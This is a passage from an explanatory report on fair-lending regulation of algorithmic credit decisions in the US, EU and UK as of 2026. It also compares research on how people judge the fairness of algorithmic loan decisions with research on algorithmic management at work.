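Under the CFPB's current rules, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) no longer supports disparate-impact claims. The bureau proposed this change in November 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that it adopted the proposal largely as written. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July.

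The bureau relies mainly on the wording of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" traits such as race and sex. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the bureau doesn't read this phrase as referring to the effects of an action. The bureau also noted that the Supreme Court has never held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under every antidiscrimination law. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* says the change could reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk.

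Opponents of disparate impact liability argue that it pushes lenders to manage approval rates by group instead of judging individuals. This is a real risk. In the earlier two-group example, the cheapest way to close the gap was to refuse good applicants from the better-off group, which helped nobody.

Consumer advocates oppose the new rule. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule removes much of the bureau's power to enforce fair lending. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* notes that tests of outcomes had been central to fair lending for half a century. The old regulation said the legislative history indicated that Congress had intended an effects test.

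However the courts interpret the wording, a test of intent is poorly suited to credit algorithms, which can use proxies for ethnicity without any employee knowing. A lender that deliberately uses a postcode to exclude an ethnic group is still engaging in disparate treatment, but an applicant would have to prove that intent.

It is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In the meantime, federal regulators are unlikely to bring disparate impact cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC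 Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*.

The CFPB rule also restricts efforts to lend more to disadvantaged groups. Lenders can set up special-purpose credit programmes for people who might otherwise be refused, but they can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible.

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over housing loans under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The Act covers mortgages and loans for home repairs, so a borrower has more federal protection on a $10,000 loan to fix a roof than on a $10,000 loan to fix a car.

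Some states also apply disparate impact to other kinds of credit:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| New Jersey | Adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate impact under its civil rights law, including for credit |
| Massachusetts | Pursued Earnest in 2025 partly over the unequal effects of its model |
| New York | Bans discrimination in credit under its own human rights law; its regulator looked for unintended discrimination in the Apple Card investigation |

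New York's position is less certain than New Jersey's, because a regulator's approach in one investigation doesn't bind the courts. Colorado's position is weaker than it once looked. In 2024 the state passed a law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending, with duties to assess risks and notify people. *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* (Samayoa, June 2026) criticises the state for retreating, and argues that describing an AI's role in plain language is not the same as explaining its reasoning.

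Civil rights groups fear that Congress will weaken the protections further. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Common Cause and others (2026) objected to a section of a digital-assets bill that would let financial firms test AI with exemptions from existing laws. They argue that firms could experiment on borrowers without expecting enforcement.

European law still covers unintended effects, which it calls indirect discrimination. EU directives prohibit it on grounds of ethnicity and sex in the supply of services, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers these and several other traits. In both places, a lender can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Predicting default is clearly a legitimate aim, so the outcome of a dispute about the postcode would probably depend on whether the lender could predict default nearly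 as well without it.

### Duties on the lender's system

Applicants can use the rights described so far only after a lender has assessed them. The EU's AI Act is meant to improve lenders' AI systems before that point. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

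These duties were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed by an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will now apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

Supporters of the delay say companies need technical standards and guidelines before they can comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A lender can hardly prove it has checked its data properly if nobody has agreed what a proper check involves. The delay makes borrowers wait another 16 months for the protection. Many may wait longer, because a system already in use on the starting date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

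It is also unclear how many ordinary scorecards the Act covers. Under European Commission guidelines, some uses of logistic regression may not count as AI. A lender with a simple scorecard might therefore have fewer duties than one with a neural network, even if both refuse the same people.

The amendments do make it easier to look for discrimination. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Auditors need this wider basis because the GDPR strictly limits the use of data about ethnicity.

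Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its financial regulator, the FCA, relies on general rules. Among them, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their part of the business. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) considered whether these rules would be enough as firms and consumers hand more decisions to AI.

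According to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), the Mills Review called the existing framework a credible foundation. But it concluded that the FCA can't keep supervising firms only one at a time, because many of them depend on the same AI. If 20 lenders buy the same flawed model, an applicant it wrongly rates as a bad risk may be refused by all 20.

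A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are. The firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI and, later in 2026, to publish examples of good and poor practice. Because the rules are general, they cover both scorecards and neural networks, but lenders and borrowers can't easily tell what counts as a good outcome for someone who has been refused credit. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers to serious harm.

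In April 2026, the OCC and two other US bank regulators revised their guidance on testing and managing models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) takes a more risk-based approach than the guidance it replaces. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, welcomed the update because the old guidance predated important changes in technology.

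In November the OCC added a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and suggests closer human oversight and stronger controls where a failure would do more damage.

However, the OCC (2026) says in a footnote that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which include most of the scorecards and machine-learning models that lenders use to predict default. The new framework matters more for a bank that asks a language model to recommend a decision or lets an AI agent process the application. The framework isn't binding either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says it creates no new expectations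 for banks and leaves their legal obligations unchanged.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complained that the OCC doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also said the framework doesn't hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC does not appear to have replied.

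ECOA already requires banks to give specific reasons, whichever technology they use. But that duty protects borrowers less if no examiner checks whether the reasons are accurate, and a voluntary framework doesn't guarantee that check. The charge of inconsistency also has some basis, because the OCC says that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, while the framework, in Morrison Foerster's summary, suggests that boards may set one.

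Better Markets gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all. In a broader report the week before, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models. The audits would be the bigger change, since federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for most refusals.

### One refusal in New York, Berlin and London

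Suppose the applicant with 530 points asked an online bank for the equivalent of $10,000 to buy a car, and its software refused her without anyone looking at the application. Her options depend on what she thinks went wrong.

| Her complaint | New York | Berlin | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late payment belongs to someone else | Dispute it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate | Ask the bureau to correct it, normally within a month | Ask the credit reference agency to correct it, normally within a month |
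| She paid late because she was in hospital | Ask the bank to reconsider, which it can decline to do | Ask for a human review, which the bank must provide | Ask for human intervention, which the bank must provide |
| The bank's postcode rule disadvantages her ethnic group | Try a claim under state law, or prove intent under federal law | Claim indirect discrimination under German equal treatment law | Claim indirect discrimination under the Equality Act |

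In New York she is most likely to learn about the late payment without asking many questions, because the bank must give her its main reasons or offer to. In Berlin she can ask the bank to explain its assessment and, if the bank relied heavily on a SCHUFA score, she can ask SCHUFA as well. Her right to a review comes from the German legislation that implements the EU directive, because a directive alone doesn't bind a private bank.

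In London, the bank must name the credit reference agency if the agency's data led to the refusal. She can add a note of up to 200 words to her file, and explaining the hospital stay there may help. If the bank rejects her complaint or takes more than eight weeks to answer, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

The postcode complaint is the hardest to pursue in all three cities. The bank might give her postcode as a reason, but it wouldn't have to tell her how many people in each ethnic group it approved. She would need a regulator, a campaign group or a court to obtain those figures. In New York, she would now have to rely mainly on the state, because the federal examiners who could demand these figures from a national bank have instructions not to ask.

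## How does lending differ from algorithmic management at work?

Algorithmic management is the use of algorithms to hire, schedule, assign, evaluate or dismiss workers. Researchers who study automated lending often build on studies of algorithmic management and reuse their questionnaires. But a borrower's relationship with a lender is quite different from a worker's relationship with an employer.

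People object strongly to algorithms that hire or evaluate workers, but much less to algorithms that assign routine tasks. Their objections to algorithms that decide ordinary consumer loans seem to fall in between. People probably value explanations and appeals both at work and in lending, but those who object strongly to an algorithm at work may not object as strongly to one at a bank.

### Customer and worker

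| | Typical loan | Typical job | A case that blurs the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the algorithm decides | Once per application | Every shift or task | A card limit that the lender recalculates every month |
| What a dissatisfied person can do | Apply elsewhere | Quit and lose the income | A courier who works for several delivery apps |
| What the algorithm judges | Chance of repayment | Skill and effort | A business loan that depends on the owner's ability |
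| Whom people can compare themselves with | Usually nobody | Colleagues | Spouses who compare their credit limits |
| Main legal protection | Credit and consumer law | Labour law and collective bargaining | A self-employed courier |

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, stresses the difference in power. Consumers can often decide whether to use an algorithm, whereas workers find it much harder to reject one that their employer has built into its management. But a borrower whom only one lender will consider can't borrow elsewhere, while a courier with three delivery apps can ignore a bad offer from one and take a job from another. The courier still has more to lose if an app closes her account, because she loses her rating and part of her income. Unlike an employer, a lender also can't tell the borrower when to start work.

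Job applicants have more in common with loan applicants than with employees. They apply once, can try elsewhere and aren't yet under anyone's authority. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

A lender that adjusts credit limits every month supervises its customers somewhat as an employer supervises staff. Suppose a borrower owes $1,400 on a card with a $5,000 limit, and the lender cuts the limit to $3,000 after an expensive month. She is now using 47% of her limit instead of 28%, although she hasn't borrowed any more. On the scorecard in the opening section, she would lose 25 points with the next lender. She may start to monitor her spending, much as a call-centre worker keeps track of time.

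Repayment is also easier to check than good work. A lender eventually learns whether each borrower has repaid, while a call-centre worker can handle a complaint well and still leave the customer angry. But some work is easy to measure, such as counting parcels in a warehouse, and some lending requires judgement, such as deciding whether the owner of a new bakery can run it.

Workers can usually see how their colleagues are treated. A barista can check the rota to see who got the good shifts, while a refused loan applicant usually sees only her own letter. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* cites research on human decisions which found that people pay more attention to other people's outcomes than to information about the process. Explanations may therefore matter more to borrowers, who seldom know how others fared. The couples who complained about the Apple Card could compare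 their outcomes, however, and couriers who work alone may have to go online to compare their pay.

Some laws cover both settings. The GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions apply to online recruitment and credit applications, and the EU's AI Act classes systems that hire or evaluate workers as high-risk, as it does systems that score borrowers. One difference is that workers can act together. A union can negotiate over scheduling software, and a German works council has a say in whether an employer introduces technology that monitors staff. Borrowers generally have to use their rights alone, and they have no equivalent body to negotiate a lender's cut-off.

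Self-employed couriers have often lacked the protections that employees and customers get, because they are neither. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Borrowers in the EU who are refused credit get a human review only if they ask for one.

### Four decisions at work

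In September 2016, Lee ran an experiment with 228 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about one decision, made by either a manager or an algorithm:

- A factory assigns Chris to check a machine part, based on how often parts have failed before.
- A coffee shop calls Riley in at a few hours' notice because it expects more customers.
- A technology company reviews Alex's job application, along with thousands of others, to choose people for interviews.
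- A call centre evaluates Jayln from the content and tone of recorded calls.

In a pilot test, 21 people rated whether an algorithm or a manager would do each task better, on a scale from 1 (the algorithm) to 3 (the manager). The averages were 1.4 for assigning work, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for evaluation. Lee therefore treats assignment and scheduling as needing "mechanical" skills, and hiring and evaluation as needing "human" skills.

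The table shows the average ratings in the main experiment on seven-point scales, with the manager's first and the algorithm's second. The last column shows how participants thought the worker would feel, and higher numbers are more positive.

| Decision | Fairness | Trust | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | 6.21 / 5.90 | 5.33 / 5.52 | 4.70 / 4.61 |
| Scheduling | 3.96 / 3.61 | 3.66 / 3.29 | 3.07 / 2.86 |
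| Hiring | 5.78 / 4.20 | 5.37 / 3.55 | 4.55 / 3.75 |
| Evaluation | 6.11 / 3.39 | 5.00 / 2.48 | 4.39 / 3.23 |

The algorithm did significantly worse on all three ratings for hiring and evaluation. The fairness gaps were about 1.2 standard deviations for hiring and 2.4 for evaluation, compared with 0.33 in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment.

Lee had expected people to consider the algorithm fairer for hiring and evaluation because it wouldn't have favourites, and a few participants did argue this. But about half of those who read about the hiring algorithm thought its decision was unfair, mostly because it would lack intuition, look for keywords or miss qualities that are hard to measure. Most who read about the evaluation algorithm doubted that it could understand tone of voice or how people interact. Some also thought it demeaning for a machine to judge a person, and one wrote that Alex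 "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine".

None of the ratings for assignment or scheduling differed significantly between the manager and the algorithm, but participants gave different reasons for similar ratings. They tended to think a manager's decision was fair because managing was the manager's job, and that an algorithm's decision was fair because the algorithm was efficient and unbiased. Some thought Chris would be proud that his manager had picked him. Some expected him to feel watched by the algorithm, while others thought it would make his job easier.

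Lee's study was too small to support its conclusion that people considered managers and algorithms equally fair for mechanical tasks. With fewer than 30 people per version, the algorithm's true fairness rating could be as much as 0.9 points lower than the manager's on assignment and 1.3 points lower on scheduling. Both received low ratings on scheduling, mainly because participants objected to the short notice.

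It's also hard to tell whether the need for human skills caused the larger gaps. Hiring and evaluation can affect someone's whole career, while a coffee shop shift lasts an afternoon, so people may just want a human to make the more important decisions.

The decision-maker's power over the person doesn't explain the pattern either. Riley works under a boss, yet people rated the scheduling algorithm about as fair as the manager. Alex is only an applicant and could look for another job, but people clearly preferred a human to review his application.

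More recent ratings follow a similar order. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 100 uses and treatments of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with about 70 people rating each.

| Use of AI | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Create work schedules | 5.70 |
| Monitor employees' productivity | 4.56 |
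| Evaluate performance and decide on promotions | 3.64 |
| Make hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 |

Only the hiring question specified that no human would review the decision, which may have lowered its rating. Monitoring was rated higher than the worries about Chris being watched would suggest, perhaps because an employer can collect data about someone's work without letting a computer decide what happens to them.

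### Is a loan more like a shift or a job interview?

Lee's experiment didn't include loans, and lending could count as either a mechanical task or one that needs human judgment. It looks mechanical because a scorecard adds up numbers from a credit file, and the lender can check its predictions against later repayments. But someone also has to decide whether a missed payment matters if the applicant was in hospital, which looks more like a job for a human. Which description fits better probably depends on the loan. Deciding on a car loan from the applicant's salary and existing debts is more mechanical than deciding on a loan to open a bakery.

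The earlier loan experiments suggest that people don't see consumer lending the way they see hiring. Some results favoured the human and others the algorithm, and the clearest differences were about a third of a standard deviation. If people thought that assessing a loan required mainly human skills, we would expect larger differences that always favoured the human. However, those experiments asked different questions from Lee's and usually gave participants much more information about the decision.

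A Swiss survey provides a better comparison, because it asked about both loans and hiring. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents were less willing to leave hiring decisions to AI than loan decisions. Of the seven decisions in the survey, hiring was among the three they were least willing to leave to AI, along with releasing prisoners and stopping medical treatment.

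People still wanted humans to be involved in lending. The survey measured preferred human control on a scale where 1 meant AI alone, 2 meant that AI decides and a human checks, 3 meant that a human decides with advice from AI, and 4 meant a human alone. The average for loans rose from 2.55 to 2.81. The average Swiss response in 2023 was therefore closest to having a human decide with advice from AI.

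The survey's wording may have made loans seem more suitable for AI. It described a loan decision as "based on their credit history" and an interview decision as based on a CV. A credit history already sounds like data, while many people expect a human to read their CV. The survey also asked what people found acceptable, which isn't quite the same as what they find fair.

Eriksson and colleagues didn't ask about loans. The closest item was probably using AI to decide who is eligible for government benefits, which scored 3.59, almost the same as performance reviews. If people think of loans in the same way, lending is further from scheduling than the Swiss results suggest. But people may feel entitled to benefits in a way they don't with loans.

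Opinions about which tasks suit a computer can also change. Lee thought people might stop preferring humans for hiring and evaluation as algorithms got better at these tasks. AI improved greatly between the two Swiss surveys, yet people wanted more human control over loans in the second. Of the seven decisions, men's acceptance of AI fell significantly only for loans.

### Loans and promotions in one study

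In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Reuben Binns and colleagues wrote cases in which a computer turned someone down for a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, bumped them from an overbooked flight, or froze their bank account on suspicion of money laundering. A computer made every decision and all the outcomes were bad, so the study can't show when people would rather have a human decide.

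The researchers first asked 19 people in Britain to think aloud about 15 cases. Participants made some of the same complaints about work and credit, particularly when a computer judged one person by the records of others. One said that a lender's system should look at the applicant's ability to repay, not at the characteristics of people who couldn't. Another pointed out that one person's poor performance didn't mean a similar person would perform badly.

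Other reactions depended more on the person's relationship with the organisation making the decision. One participant said sarcastically of a refused promotion, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Few people expect a lender to value them in this way. Participants also cared whether the person could have acted differently. One approved of a loan refusal because it showed the applicant that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough to get the loan.

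The online part of the study tested four kinds of explanation: how much each factor counted, what would have to change, what happened to a similar person in the past, and how often the computer made the same decision about people who shared a trait such as age or sex. In the main experiment, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made a significant difference only for loans, where it affected how appropriate people thought the factors were and, barely, how fair they thought the process was. With so many comparisons, the second result could easily be due to chance.

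Another 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four different lenders or insurers, each giving a different kind of explanation. This time the kind of explanation mattered more. People gave lower fairness ratings when the explanation described a similar past customer, especially compared with an explanation of what would have to change for a different decision.

The researchers left promotions out of this part because they couldn't make the situation realistic. An employee can't ask four companies about the same promotion the way a borrower can apply to four lenders and be refused by each. Borrowers who shop around can compare explanations, so they may notice a poor one that an employee would accept with nothing to compare it to.

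Binns and colleagues included both loans and promotions in their main experiment, but they report no direct test of whether people considered one fairer than the other. They do say that differences between the situations tended to obscure differences between the explanations. In an extreme case, nearly everyone in the first part of the study thought the decisions about flights were very unfair, so the researchers dropped them from the online experiments.

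### Why results from one setting may not predict another

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* reviewed 39 studies found by March 2021. Eleven were about criminal justice and seven about work. Fourteen compared human decisions with algorithmic ones, and the review doesn't describe any of those as about loans.

In several studies of hiring and criminal justice, people considered humans fairer than algorithms, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context and things that are hard to measure. But in a study of university admissions, participants considered the algorithm fairer. Hiring and admissions both involve choosing among applicants, so even similar tasks can produce opposite results.

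In one study, which fits Lee's findings, people considered humans fairer for complex tasks and algorithms fairer for simple ones. In another, participants considered algorithms fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice, which doesn't fit the idea that people want a human whenever a lot is at stake. People's views may also depend on which humans the algorithm would replace. In an American study of policing, black respondents considered automated decisions fairer, but only if black people were poorly represented among the human decision makers.

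Perceived unfairness can also have different consequences in hiring and lending. The review describes studies in which people who considered a hiring algorithm unfair were less interested in the job and more likely to consider suing. In the lending games described earlier, players responded mostly to their own chances of approval. An employer might therefore lose good applicants by seeming unfair, while an unfair lender could keep many of its customers, at least if they have nowhere else to borrow.

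### Questions written for employees

The questionnaires in many lending studies come from research on how employees judge their organisations. The pilot study by Schoeffer and colleagues adapted most of its questions about procedural and informational fairness from a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Justice in the Workplace*. It also took a question about trust from Lee, and others from research on online shopping and government websites.

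Some workplace survey questions can favour an algorithm. In the pilot, one question about procedural fairness was whether decisions were based on facts, "not personal biases and opinions". People tend to associate fact-based decisions with computers, so an algorithm could get a high rating even if its predictions were poor.

Researchers have also dropped questions on which a human might do better than an algorithm. Binns and colleagues left out one about whether people could express their views and feelings, partly because it seemed too specific to humans. A lender that never listens to its applicants would therefore not score lower for it in such a survey. The experiment about Kim's loan did include a question about whether she had a voice.

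The idea of deserving an outcome also fits lending less well than work. People can ask whether a bonus reflects a worker's effort, but a loan isn't a reward. An applicant who has just lost her job through no fault of her own may not deserve a refusal, even though she is unlikely to repay. One participant in Binns and colleagues' study called a computer's decision "not fair at all really" but understandable from the company's point of view. Asking whether an applicant deserved a refusal doesn't separate these two judgments.

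Workplace questionnaires can also miss things that matter mainly to borrowers, such as the interest rate, access to their phone data, or whether the loan will leave them with a debt they can't repay. In the pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues, people gave consistent answers to related questions. This suggests the survey is reliable, but it doesn't show that the questions cover what borrowers mean by fairness.

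People may not separate the different kinds of fairness in the same way either. In Binns and colleagues' online study, ratings of whether the process was fair and whether the outcome was deserved correlated at 0.69, compared with 0.48 in an analysis of 45 earlier studies of organisations and institutions. Perhaps people distinguish less between process and outcome when a computer decides. But participants in the online study answered single questions about invented people one after another, which could also have made their answers more alike.

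Of the 39 studies in the 2021 review, 16 adapted existing fairness questionnaires and seven asked only one question. The review found no validated questionnaire that measured the different kinds of fairness specifically for algorithms. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose to start by asking people how they think a system works and which information it may legitimately use. They expect people to judge a system against this understanding, even if it is wrong, and against the norms of the setting. The project is at an early stage and has no results yet.

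### Which findings carry over

Appeals and explanations probably matter in both settings, since they made a difference in Kim's case and to the job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues. In both, people also worry that algorithms leave out individual circumstances. Some of Lee's participants objected that the scheduling algorithm wouldn't account for how far Riley had to travel or whether he was under stress, much as borrowers object that a scorecard doesn't account for a stay in hospital.

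The large gaps that Lee found for hiring and evaluation don't carry over to consumer loans, where experiments have found smaller gaps in both directions. Some fintech customers were more satisfied with a refusal from AI, but employers can't assume that rejected staff would be too.

It's less clear whether human involvement matters more at work. Human involvement mattered a lot to the job seekers but had no detectable effect in Kim's case. This could be because only the job seekers compared systems side by side.

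Whether the decision affects participants personally may also matter. Wang and colleagues note that people affected by a decision react differently from observers. They surveyed people looking for work, whereas Lee's participants and most of those in the loan experiments judged what happened to someone else.
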